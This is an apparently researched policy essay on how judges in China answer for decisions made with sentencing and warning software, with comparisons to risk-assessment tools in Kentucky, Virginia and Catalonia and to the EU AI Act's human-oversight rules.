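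Judges have better protection than before. *The long march to professionalizing judicial discipline in China* (Finder, 2021) describes older court rules under which an accused judge could not have a representative at the hearing, submit further evidence or call witnesses. The 2021 procedure lets judges present evidence and defend themselves. But most judges are also Party members, and Finder explains that the Party's discipline inspectors can investigate them separately and detain them for long periods. Judges can also be punished for private conduct, such as having a lover or gambling during working hours.

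Ding Lianghua (2024), a law professor, argues in *法官责任的层次及展开* that judges still answer for violations too minor for the disciplinary committee. Many courts also review judgments that a higher court has changed. If they find an error, the judge can lose points in the annual evaluation, part of the year-end bonus or a promotion. Most judges are much more likely to face these penalties than dismissal.

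### How often courts punish judges

In 2025 the authorities punished nine SPC staff and 995 local court staff for abusing their power over trials or enforcement, according to the SPC's report. These 1,004 people included staff who were not judges. Even if all of them had been judges, they would have made up less than 1% of the country's judges, whose number Finder puts at about 120,000.

These figures are a very poor measure of honest mistakes, because they combine everyone who used trial or enforcement power to break the law or Party discipline. There appears to be no national count of judges whom courts disciplined for a wrong judgment. Ding writes that courts have fairly thoroughly carried out the first half of the 2015 slogan, letting judges decide, but that the second half, making judges answer for their decisions, has met obstacles. In 2021 the Party's central political-legal commission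 held a special meeting to advance the second half.

Retrials also offer evidence, since liability for a wrong judgment usually depends on one. In 2021, courts acquitted 116 wrongly convicted people on retrial. In 2025 they acquitted 39, a fall of 66%. Petitions against criminal judgments fell by only about 13% over the same period, from 30,000 to 26,000. The SPC presents the fall in acquittals as a sign of better justice, and part of it may be. But either the petitions had become much weaker or courts had become less willing to admit mistakes. Lifelong responsibility gives courts a reason to be unwilling, because each acquittal raises the question of which colleague was at fault.

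No public disciplinary case seems to have depended on whether a judge followed or rejected AI output. This could have mattered in some cases without becoming public, because judgments seldom include what the software proposed and courts keep most of their findings about judges' mistakes internal.

### One wrong sentence, five possible culprits

Take the thief from the earlier examples, who stole 8,000 yuan, pleaded guilty and returned the money, and whose sentence should be 8.4 months. Suppose the sentencing software can't read the handwritten receipt for the repayment. It allows a reduction of 20% instead of 40%:

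12 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.20) = 10.8 months

The prosecutor recommends 10.8 months and the judge adopts it. A separate warning program does detect the repayment and sends an alert to the division chief, who closes it without opening the file. The thief serves the full term before a retrial finds that it was 2.4 months too long.

| | What went wrong | Who could act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built software that can't read handwriting | The court, under its contract | A repair, perhaps a financial claim |
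| Court that bought the system | Did not test it on handwritten papers | Nobody whom the 2022 opinions name | Probably nothing |
| Prosecutor | Did not check for a receipt | The procuratorate | A minor sanction at most |
| Judge | Did not check for a receipt | The judge's own court | A mark against the judge in the evaluation |
| Division chief | Ignored the alert | The chief's own court | Liability only for serious fault |

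The developer is the hardest for the thief to hold responsible. Judicial discipline doesn't apply to a company, and the thief has no contract with it. A civil claim might also fail if the company had taken reasonable care. The SPC's March 2026 report approvingly mentions a ruling that cleared the developer of a generative AI service after an error, because the developer had taken due care and the error had not harmed the plaintiff.

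The court that bought the system perhaps made the most important mistake by not testing it on a few hundred old files, which would probably have revealed the problem. The same error may also have occurred in every other case with a handwritten receipt. Yet the 2022 opinions don't specify which official had to order such a test. The thief is unlikely to get money from the state, because China's State Compensation Law generally allows compensation for a served sentence only when the retrial ends in an acquittal, and this thief is guilty.

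The prosecutor and the judge can't easily defend themselves, because the receipt was in the file. None of the seven exemptions clearly fits the judge, since the receipt wasn't new evidence and overlooking it wasn't a reasonable view of the facts. But formal discipline requires both gross negligence and serious consequences, and an investigator could easily decide that 2.4 months isn't a serious enough consequence.

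The 2021 guidance on sensitive cases, which Finder and Papagianneas analysed, makes the division chief formally liable, but only for serious fault. An ordinary theft case would fall under that guidance only because its outcome conflicts with those of similar cases. The platform's log would help prove that the chief saw the alert, but the court president decides whether to investigate and may work with the chief every day.

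The outcome would be even less fair if the judge had been right. Suppose the judge finds the receipt and drafts a sentence of 8.4 months, but the warning program misses the receipt and flags the sentence as too lenient. The chief asks the judge to reconsider, and the judge gives in and raises the sentence to 10.8 months. The chief caused the error but followed the rules, because asking a judge to reconsider is lawful supervision. The judge has signed the 10.8-month sentence despite knowing the correct one.

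Court leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases under the sign-off system in 2025, according to the SPC's report, equal to about 39% of the trial and enforcement cases that courts concluded that year. The principle that the person who decides should answer for the decision is hard to apply in these cases, because the judge could not issue the judgment alone.

### Does the threat make judges careful?

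Supporters of firm personal liability can point to the old case-approval system, under which judges and leaders could blame each other. Judges who know they will be blamed personally have a reason to read the file, which fits the finding that accountability reduces automation bias.

But careful checking takes a lot of time, and punishment is uncertain. Suppose a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year spends an extra 20 minutes on each, comparing the software's summary with the file. That takes 248 hours, or 31 working days, a year. If 2% of the summaries contain a serious mistake, the judge catches about 15 a year. If only one in 100 such mistakes would have led to discipline, the judge spends about 1,650 hours over nearly seven years to prevent one punishment.

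These figures are invented. A judge who fears dismissal might still think checking is worth the time, but one who expects to lose only part of a bonus probably wouldn't. Many judges would check anyway, out of conscience rather than fear of liability.

Fear of punishment can also make judges focus on protecting themselves instead of deciding cases well. By 2006 Beijing's No. 1 Intermediate Court had abolished its system for punishing judges over wrongly decided cases. Its president said nobody could clearly define such a case and that fear of sanctions made judges less willing to decide independently, according to *Beijing Court Announces Reform of Judicial Disciplinary System* (2006) by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. The legal scholar Carl Minzner also found that disciplining judges for legal errors caused important practical problems in Chinese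 courts. In a court that uses AI, the easiest way for a judge who fears punishment to avoid standing out is to accept the usual outcome.

The 2015 rules require serious fault for liability and include seven exemptions, which makes them a clear improvement on punishing judges for any reversal. Personal liability probably deters bribery and gross carelessness, but it is much less likely to make a busy judge look for an error in a plausible recommendation.

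### Blame for what judges cannot inspect

The opposing view is that the rules hold judges responsible for systems they cannot examine. According to Wu and Lin, the companies behind these systems keep their algorithms closed as trade secrets. Article 6 of the 2022 opinions calls for explainable systems but gives individual judges no right to see the code, the training data or any test results.

This complaint is fairer for some errors than for others. A judge can find a receipt in the case file without understanding neural networks, so it is reasonable to hold the judge responsible for the facts of the case, as long as the court allows enough time to read the file.

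An error in the software's weights is different, because it soon looks like normal practice and a single judge is unlikely to notice it. Formally punishing the judge would be unfair, but it would also be unlikely, because a sentence within the legal range would usually pass as reasonable. The developer and the court would probably not be held responsible either, and many defendants would have served too long. For errors like this, it is a bigger problem that nobody answers for them than that someone might be blamed unfairly.

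Wu and Lin call the habit of blaming the software "accountability avoidance". They argue that the system's complexity lets the developer, the prosecutor and the judge each blame someone else, though their published summary describes no case in which the excuse worked.

Following the software is not a legal exemption, so it should not excuse a judge's wrong decision. The excuse could still work in practice, because an investigator has to decide whether the judge was grossly negligent, and a judge who used the court's official system and reached the same figure as the prosecutor may look merely careless.

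The rule that only judges bear judicial responsibility may give everyone else an excuse. Court leaders still have a duty to supervise, and companies are still bound by their contracts with the court. But a developer can say that the output was only a reference, a court can say that the judge was free to ignore it, and a leader can say that the judge signed the decision.

Courts could keep judges responsible and still make these excuses harder to use. A named official could approve each system, report its known error rates to the judges who use it, and answer for any failure to test it. Shenzhen's guide does some of this by making two departments responsible for testing an agent's tools. But two departments that share a duty can blame each other, much as judges and leaders did under the case-approval system.

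## What defendants, lawyers and the public can check

Defendants, lawyers and outside researchers can still expose an error that no official is held responsible for, if they are able to find it. For example, the thief who returned the money got 10.8 months instead of 8.4 because the software couldn't read a handwritten receipt. To complain about the software, the thief would first have to know that it had proposed 10.8 months and given too little credit for the repayment.

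### What the defendant hears

Chinese courts have no clear duty to disclose their use of AI to defendants. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice points out that the 2022 opinions leave open whether courts must tell the parties, and that they are a policy guideline rather than an enforceable regulation. In Shanghai, according to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers often don't know that anyone has used the 206 system in their case.

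Defendants are most likely to learn about the software during plea talks, when a prosecutor may quote its prediction to encourage a guilty plea. Even then, they hear a range of months but not which facts the system considered.

At least one court demands much more openness from litigants. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court suspected that a lawyer in a dispute over an arbitration agreement had used AI to prepare a submission. It ordered the lawyer to disclose which tools were used, for what purpose and which parts of the documents they had affected, and to confirm that a qualified person had checked the result. The court's trial guidelines of September 2025 reportedly also require litigants to hand over their input data and prompts if their use of AI could affect the outcome.

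Xiamen's rules come from one specialised civil court and don't apply to a theft case in Shanghai. But the court adopted them for fairness and transparency, which matter at least as much when a court uses AI to help decide how long someone spends in prison. If the defendant in the theft case had a right to the same information, he could easily spot the missing receipt.

Other laws offer limited help. Evidence in a criminal case must be authentic, relevant and legally obtained, and the Oxford Institute considers that this rule covers evidence AI has generated or analysed. A lawyer could use it to challenge a facial recognition match from the police. But a sentence predicted by AI isn't evidence of what the defendant did, so a court could decide that the rule doesn't apply to it.

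The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. A court could reply that the judge made the decision, since only judges may decide cases. That rule is meant to protect defendants from the software, but it also weakens their claim to see what the software did.

Guo and Yang (2025) conclude in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* that Chinese law does not yet comprehensively regulate judicial AI. Ma Changshan, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that algorithmic decisions in courts need their own rules and remedies.

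### What a lawyer can do without access

According to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers cannot use the 206 system or challenge its algorithms. The companies that supply such systems treat the workings as trade secrets. Secrecy is easier to justify for the code than for the output, because the proposed sentence and the list of facts the system found in the thief's file concern a single case and reveal little about how the program works. If the lawyer could see that list, one line reading "money returned: no" would be enough to find the mistake.

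A rival who collected thousands of these lists could probably work out the weights, much as Bai estimated the weight of each factor from published judgments, and a company might object to this. But its interest in hiding the weights seems fairly weak, because public money paid for the system and the weights affect how long people spend in prison.

Lawyers have their own AI tools. Caixin reported that in a 2026 survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, 406 of 411 legal professionals in mainland China said they used AI at work. About 45% used only general tools, and 54% used at least one designed for law. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true share of AI users could be lower. One Chinese product, Fa Xiaotao, uses the facts of a case to estimate how often similar cases succeeded.

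The thief's lawyer could also calculate 8.4 months by hand from the sentencing guidelines and show the judge the receipt. Access to the system matters more for an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as too little credit for surrender. A lawyer with access could run the case with and without the surrender and quickly see how much credit the system gave. Without access, the lawyer can only say that the sentence looks too long, and the prosecutor can reply that it is normal.

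### What an appeal can still catch

A defendant has ten days to appeal a criminal judgment. The appeal court must review the facts and law of the whole case, even if the defendant disputes only one point. It can't increase the sentence unless the prosecutor also challenges the judgment, a risk that may discourage appeals by defendants who pleaded guilty in return for a lighter sentence.

An appeal judge can find the receipt without knowing that software played any part. But this check is weaker if the appeal court uses the same tools as the lower court, as already happens in Shenzhen. Suppose 100 defendants get sentences that are too long because the software missed something in their files, and 30 appeal. If the appeal judges read the files afresh and notice the mistake 80% of the time, 24 defendants get a shorter sentence. If the judges rely on the same software and notice the mistake only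 20% of the time, 6 do.

These rates are invented, and the drop is inferred from how the courts have set up their systems, not measured. Shanghai's courts may face the same problem because, according to Wu and Lin, the city expects to use the 206 system in all its criminal cases.

The argument is weaker when the defendant knows what went wrong. A thief who returned the money will say so in the appeal, and the judge will probably look for the receipt even if the software's summary omits the repayment. Sharing tools does more harm when nobody in the courtroom knows about the error, for example when a defendant gets too little credit for surrendering.

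A retrial can correct a final judgment, but someone serving 10.8 months for theft may be released before a court agrees to a retrial. If a court discovers years later that its software couldn't read handwriting, the 2022 opinions don't require it to tell other defendants whose files contained handwritten receipts.

Prosecutors have also tried using software to find faulty judgments. Between December 2022 and June 2023, nine procuratorates tested a system that flagged possible problems in criminal judgments and grounds for challenging them, the Oxford Institute reports. This could help some defendants, since prosecutors can challenge a sentence for being too harsh. It would do little for the thief, because a program can't detect an overlooked receipt from a judgment that doesn't mention it. The procuratorate had also recommended the 10.8 months itself.

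### How many judgments the public can read

Outsiders who can't see the software can still study courts' judgments if the courts publish them. Yicai reports how many judgments went online each year.

| Year | Judgments put online | Share of the 2020 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million | 100% |
| 2021 | 14.9 million | 78% |
| 2022 | 10.4 million | 54% |
| 2023 | 5.0 million | 26% |
| 2024 | 9.7 million | 50% |
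| 2025 | 11.0 million | 57% |

Online publication of judgments has recovered to only a little over half its 2020 level. According to the Supreme People's Court, courts closed 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, so about 30 judgments went online for every 100 closed cases. This comparison is rough because enforcement cases often produce no judgment and some judgments go online in a later year.

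Some of the gaps are legitimate. Benjamin Liebman told Wang, before most of the decline, that mediated and family cases were never meant to go online, and that many other gaps came from slow bureaucracy and a lack of resources. But he also saw fairly good evidence that courts tended not to post sensitive cases, such as those involving powerful companies. By then the SPC had limited how many search results each user could view, officially to stop companies from copying the data in bulk.

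In 2023 the SPC told courts to build a national database of judgments. It opened in January 2024, and only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network. The database may help judges find similar cases, but it can't replace publication. Liebman explained that judges under outside pressure could answer that the judgment was going online, so they couldn't help. That excuse is much weaker when the judgment will stay on an internal network.

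### When unusual cases go missing

Missing judgments harm research most when the published ones aren't typical. Suppose a city has 1,000 theft cases. The average sentence is 8 months in the 900 routine cases and 14 months in the 100 disputed ones, with a standard deviation of 2 months in each group. The court publishes half of the routine judgments but only a tenth of the disputed ones.

| | All judgments | Published judgments |
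|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 460 |
| Average sentence | 8.6 months | 8.1 months |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 months | 2.2 months |
| Deviation score of a 14-month sentence | 2.0 | 2.7 |

If the court used to publish everything, a researcher would conclude that sentences had become about a fifth more uniform, although no judge had changed anything. Courts were installing much of their software in the same years that publication fell, so a study of court AI could easily mistake the effect of missing judgments for an effect of the software.

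Software trained on the published judgments would make the same mistake and, as the last row shows, rate an ordinary sentence for a disputed theft as more suspicious than it is. Shenzhen's courts trained their drafting model partly on China Judgments Online, so gaps in that database could affect what the model has learned about rare or sensitive disputes.

Courts could reduce this problem by training their models on the internal database. But that would leave outsiders even worse off, because they couldn't see the cases behind a recommendation or rebuild the model to test it. Liu Zhuang, who thinks public oversight is the most important source of trust in the courts, told Yicai that all judgments should eventually go online. That would improve the models and help people check them, though courts would have to take more care to remove personal details.

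### What an outside auditor would need

Even publishing every judgment wouldn't be enough to audit the software, because judgments seldom include its recommendations. To check a system properly, a university or lawyers' association would need at least five kinds of information.

| What the auditor needs | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Falls in Shenzhen's appeals and reversals | How often the software was wrong, by an expert's assessment |
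| Alert counts | The number of warning models in Shanghai | How many alerts they sent and how many were right |
| Override rates | How often Shanghai's judges accepted prosecutors' recommendations | How often judges and prosecutors departed from the software |
| Outcomes by group | Some judgments, which often give the defendant's sex and age | What the software recommended for each defendant |
| Procurement terms | Shanghai's tender specifications | Whether the product met them, and who pays if it fails |

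Procurement is the most open of the five, because Shanghai's specifications describe in detail what the court asked for. The acceptance figures came from procuratorate data that only Wu and Lin had access to, so other researchers can't easily check them.

Courts release figures on speed more readily. Hainan's high court reports that its drafting system cuts the time for written judgments by 70% and for procedural documents by up to 90%, according to the Oxford Institute. Neither figure measures mistakes in the documents. The Institute says Jiangsu's warning platform uses a fixed threshold but doesn't state it, and without it an auditor can't tell whether a gap of two months would trigger a warning.

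Courts have a good reason to keep the exact alert threshold secret, because a corrupt judge who knew it could stay just below it. A court could still give the threshold to an auditor in confidence, and the risk of evasion doesn't justify hiding how many alerts were wrong.

An audit wouldn't need to be very expensive either. To estimate an error rate *p* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a random sample of about

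*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point would take a sample of around 750 cases, roughly what one Shenzhen judge closes in a year. Comparing error rates between groups of defendants would take a much larger sample.

People also have to be free to examine the courts' software and publish what they find. Liebman told Wang that academics, journalists and civil society groups do this in the United States, and that China doesn't have the same voices. That may be slightly too harsh on Chinese academics, who produced several of the studies that exposed uneven sentencing. But they mostly analysed judgments that anyone could download, and they could not test a court's own software in the same way.

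### What surveys of public trust measure

In a 2025 survey of Chinese internet users, fewer than 20% were willing to trust large language models in the justice system, Yicai reported. A centre at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and other organisations conducted the survey.

Responses to an earlier survey appear much more positive. For *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) surveyed 1,050 internet users in early 2020 and interviewed 114 people at a legal aid centre in Shanghai. General surveys of attitudes to AI are also positive. IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026) relays findings that 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and 72% trusted AI. The results differ largely because the surveys asked different questions.

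| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Do AI products and services excite you? | 84% yes |
| Chen and Li, 2020 | Would you like a machine to predict the outcome of your dispute? | 89.7% yes |
| Chen and Li, 2020 | Will big data and machine learning make legal outcomes more determinate? | 87.7% yes |
| Chen and Li, 2020 | If an algorithm and a lawyer disagree, which do you trust? | 26% algorithm, 56% lawyer |
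| Internet users, 2025 | Would you trust large language models in the justice system? | Under 20% yes |

The table paraphrases the questions. The 88% and under-20% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that trust collapsed in five years. People can expect a machine to make outcomes more predictable without expecting them to be right. The closest match to the 2025 question is the choice between an algorithm and a lawyer, and only 26% chose the algorithm in 2020. The remaining difference could come from the wording, the samples or people's experience of chatbots that invent things. Yicai doesn't give the 2025 survey's sample size or exact question, so even a small decline is uncertain.

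The 2020 sample was also younger and more urban than Chinese internet users as a whole, though adjusting for this didn't change the overall pattern of results. At the legal aid centre, where many people had a dispute of their own, 49 would have trusted the lawyer, 20 the algorithm, and 34 weren't sure. Several of those who preferred the lawyer wanted someone who could consider their whole situation.

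Low trust in court AI doesn't necessarily mean low trust in courts. Lin Xifen and colleagues, in *民众对司法判决的认同与信赖*, had 1,326 people decide whether pairs of trademarks were confusingly similar in 50 cases. Participants largely agreed with the courts' rulings, which influenced them more than opinions in the media did. But a trademark dispute tests trust less than a prison sentence would. *Algorithms in the court* reviews research from other countries, which suggests that people tend to trust human judges more than algorithms. Some studies find that how fair people consider an algorithm depends on the task.

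None of these surveys covered the way Chinese courts say they use AI, in which software makes suggestions and a judge decides. Yicai suggests that some of the distrust comes from people imagining an AI judge that decides cases on its own. If so, courts could correct the misunderstanding by telling defendants what the software did in their case.

Support for publishing judgments was much clearer. In Chen and Li's survey, 90.8% of internet users thought it had increased public confidence in the courts. Of those users, 88.1% had heard that judgments were online, and 56.1% of those who had heard had looked some up. One woman, whose employer had dismissed her after she became pregnant, said people at work tried to frighten her by boasting of connections in the courts, and that openness would make this harder. She spoke around the time publication peaked.

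Another interviewee, an elderly woman with a family dispute, trusted legal software more than a lawyer because she assumed the state must have approved it. That isn't a safe assumption for court AI, since the 2022 opinions don't make clear who should review it.

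## Which lessons hold for state decisions in other countries

Some of the problems in Chinese courts come from China's political system. The Party leads the courts, court leaders influence judges' careers and sit on the committee that can overrule them, and defence lawyers can rarely find out what the software did. A country with independent judges and assertive lawyers could use the same program and get quite different results.

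Other causes are more ordinary. A benefits office or an immigration service can also have a program that suggests an answer, targets for closing cases, and more cases than its staff can read properly. Stern and colleagues expected courts elsewhere to face similar pressures, and warned that enthusiasm for algorithms could combine with political attacks on judges' authority. Software that produces judgments has already spread to democracies. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes a platform for tax debt cases in Argentina that had generated about 6,000 decisions by September 2023 and cut the average time per case from 6.5 days to 2.86.

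### The same words in two legal systems

Lim and Akdemir, legal scholars in Singapore, compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. These are common law countries, where earlier judgments can bind courts and the opposing parties present the evidence. Officials in both systems say they want transparent, reliable and unbiased AI, but they mean different things by those terms.

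| Term | In common law courts | In Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The parties can see and challenge the use of AI | Superiors can see what the judge did |
| Reliability | The output is right in this case, and the other side can test it | The system gives uniform results within officially approved limits |
| Bias | Unequal treatment that violates a person's rights | Unequal results that threaten social stability, or a technical fault |

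In the case of the thief whose repayment the software missed, transparency in the common law sense would let the thief's lawyer see that the program had no record of the repayment. Transparency in the Chinese sense would let a division chief see whether the judge had followed the recommendation. The sentence of 10.8 months might even count as reliable in the Chinese sense if it fell within the usual range.

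American courts can also use tools whose workings are secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, although the developer kept its weights secret. The court considered statistics on the tool's overall accuracy sufficient. Still, the defendant knew about the score and could contest its use in public, which many defendants in Shanghai can't do.

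Lim and Akdemir acknowledge that they describe the Chinese systems' design and stated aims, and that practice may differ. Some of their evidence on design is also thin. They describe deviation warnings and detailed logs in Faxin 2.0, a platform they date to 2020, but they cite a 2019 white paper for these functions.

They propose requiring countries that sign an international agreement on AI to file "local meaning statements". Each country would explain, for example, whether its version of transparency lets the parties contest an output or lets superiors monitor the judge. Regular reports, modelled on the United Nations' reviews of human rights, would then compare these statements with practice. They also propose adding definitions to existing international AI principles, working through existing bodies such as UNESCO, and having judges from different systems discuss what they mean by the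 same words.

This would be inexpensive, and it would make misleading agreements harder to sign. But a government could define transparency as supervision and then comply fully without giving defendants any more information. The reports would also depend on figures that courts often don't disclose. Lim and Akdemir suggest that common law courts consider audit trails like those of the 206 system "without stifling judicial discretion", but they don't explain how courts could log every departure without putting pressure on judges.

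American judges are under less of this pressure partly because they mostly choose their own AI tools. In the December 2025 survey of federal judges, 112 of the 502 judges asked replied, according to LawNext. Only 22.4% used AI daily or weekly, mostly for legal research, and 1.8%, or about two judges, used it to draft orders or judgments. The sample is small, and judges with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The survey also suggests a weakness in leaving the choice to judges, since 24.1% had no official policy on AI for their staff and 45.5% said that court administrators had offered no training.

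### When American judges can say no

Older tools that score a defendant's risk provide better evidence of how judges treat a recommendation they are free to reject. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date before trial. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform. The median judge rejected the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

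Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a score meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of certain non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or another milder punishment. The median judge gave a milder punishment to only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for one. The strictest judges did so for around 20% and the most lenient for almost 70%. The share of all eligible offenders who got a milder punishment fell from 34% to 33%. Some judges may have had few alternatives to prison in their area, but rates were also low in many of the most populous counties.

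*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the final version of the Virginia research, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had other aims. Although these studies are recent, they cover old reforms that used simple point scores, so they offer little evidence of how judges would treat a fluent draft from a language model.

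In a newer analysis of about 131,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) shows that a recommendation can still have a large effect. Judges could already get the risk levels before the law changed, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the change. In these borderline cases, the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30–40% more common.

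This is consistent with the earlier result. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that before the law, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Even a 50% increase, Albright's estimate for the whole reform, would bring that to 48%. Stevenson and Doleac's release rate also includes defendants who paid their bail, so it could change much less.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simple model, the judge demands money bail if

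chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, for which the judge expects 50 points of blame, and a 40% chance of staying in jail because of the bail, which the judge weighs at 10 points. The judge demands money because the expected blame is 5 points, more than the 4 points for jail. If the recommendation reduces the blame for misconduct to 30 points, the expected blame falls to 3 and the judge releases the defendant without demanding money, although the risk of misconduct is still 10%.

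As a check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new about them from the score, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges may have been respecting the legislature's wishes, so the increase doesn't prove that they were trying to protect themselves. But it makes it more believable that Chinese judges and prosecutors sometimes follow software for that reason.

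A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". The Intercept (2020) reported that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

### Why Catalan prison staff rarely disagree

Prison staff in Catalonia, a region of Spain, appear to depart from their software's ratings far less often. Since 2009 they have used RisCanvi, which rates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend and informs decisions on parole and temporary leave. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, from around 2021, an official who helped run the programme estimates that the staff's final rating matches the tool's in at least 95% of cases.

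The only public performance figures at the time came from a 2014 report. RisCanvi rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of other prisoners as low risk (its specificity). AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of medium- and high-risk prisoners who reoffended, but this can't be right, because AlgorithmWatch also reports that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

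Together, the three figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, the tool would rate 468 as medium or high risk, of whom 85 (18%) would reoffend, and 532 as low risk, of whom 25 (5%) would reoffend. That difference is useful, but most prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, and staff seem to have changed very few ratings.

One possible reason staff rarely override the rating is that they trust the software too much. But they also interview the prisoners and enter the answers themselves, so the rating partly reflects their own opinion. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous could score the doubtful answers harshly and then agree with the result. As in Chinese courts, a low override rate doesn't show whether the software influenced the staff or the staff influenced the rating.

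Later evidence gives more reason for caution. Euronews (2024) reported that an audit had called RisCanvi's calculations "opaque" and that front-line staff were confused about how the tool reached its ratings. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report that the tool often lacks up-to-date training data and that many prisoners are assessed less often than the required every six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes a study in which 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid assessment at the time.

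The difference between Kentucky and Catalonia suggests that an official's position may matter as much as the software. Kentucky's judges are elected and can ignore a score without asking anyone. Catalan staff work inside a prison administration, and the position of Chinese judges is closer to theirs than to that of American judges. The tools and decisions also differ in many ways, so this is only a plausible reading of the figures.

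### Would a deviation warning satisfy EU law?

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Software is high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not if it does purely administrative work. Singh and Castillo note that tools for predicting reoffending are also high-risk. An amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

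Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose a European court installed a deviation warning, and a judge got an alert for a 6-month theft sentence because similar thieves got 8.4 months. Under the version Shanghai plans, the judge could mark the alert as unhelpful and proceed with the sentence. This could well satisfy Article 14, provided the court also told judges how often the alerts were wrong.

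Luo's version, in which the judge must justify the sentence to a court leader before proceeding, conflicts with the purpose of Article 14. But a court could argue that it had assigned the oversight to the leader, who is also human and can reject the alert. Article 14 doesn't clearly require that the judge deciding the case be able to override the software without someone else's approval.

A warning system that checked only finished judgments might avoid the duty altogether. Article 6 exempts some software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, if it isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a program that weighs a defendant's history may do that. The main barrier to Luo's version in Europe would probably be the separate legal protection of judges' independence,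 which ordinary government offices don't have.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such duties can make matters worse, because people often fail to correct algorithms and the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed tools and avoid responsibility for the harm. Martínez Cristóbal similarly calls the AI Act's oversight duty ineffective in practice, based on RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence. This conclusion is premature because the duty doesn't yet apply to such systems, but the Spanish record is a good reason to expect problems when it does.

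Spain also shows that having a human formally make a decision can weaken people's rights in a democracy. AlgorithmWatch reports that prisoners would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi rating, because judges consider the decision to be the prison administration's. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that EU limits on automated decisions have "a big hole" in such cases. China's data protection law has much the same gap.

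### Deciding before seeing the output

Agencies can reduce some of these problems by how they organise decisions. Wu and Lin think such procedures matter more than how sophisticated the technology is. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to their proposal that judges form an opinion first. Participants, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, predicted whether a released prisoner would be back in prison within two years. They then saw what an experimental version of RisCanvi predicted and could revise their answers. Their answers moved towards the tool's and became slightly more accurate.

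People can therefore decide first and still learn from software. But the experiment examined people's backgrounds and how the tool displayed risk. It didn't test the order of the steps, so it doesn't show that deciding first protects anyone from a wrong number. Writing down a first opinion would take a moderate amount of time. If it took five minutes per case, a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year would spend 62 hours on it, or about eight working days.

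However, the official's first opinion may be worse than the software's. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study in which bail judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. When they could overrule the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did. This is a strong argument for showing officials the output at some point, but it applies less to sentencing because, unlike a bail decision, a sentence of 8.4 months has no later outcome that could prove it right.

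### Sending alerts to the official

An alert that only the official sees can catch a forgotten reduction without starting an argument with a manager. The evidence is indirect. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, who had no superior to persuade, often departed from the recommendations they received. No experiment appears to have compared sending the same alerts to officials with sending them to managers.

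Managers would learn about carelessness or corruption later, but the more serious objection is that officials may use their freedom unfairly. The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to reject a moderate score and demand cash bail if the defendant was Black. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

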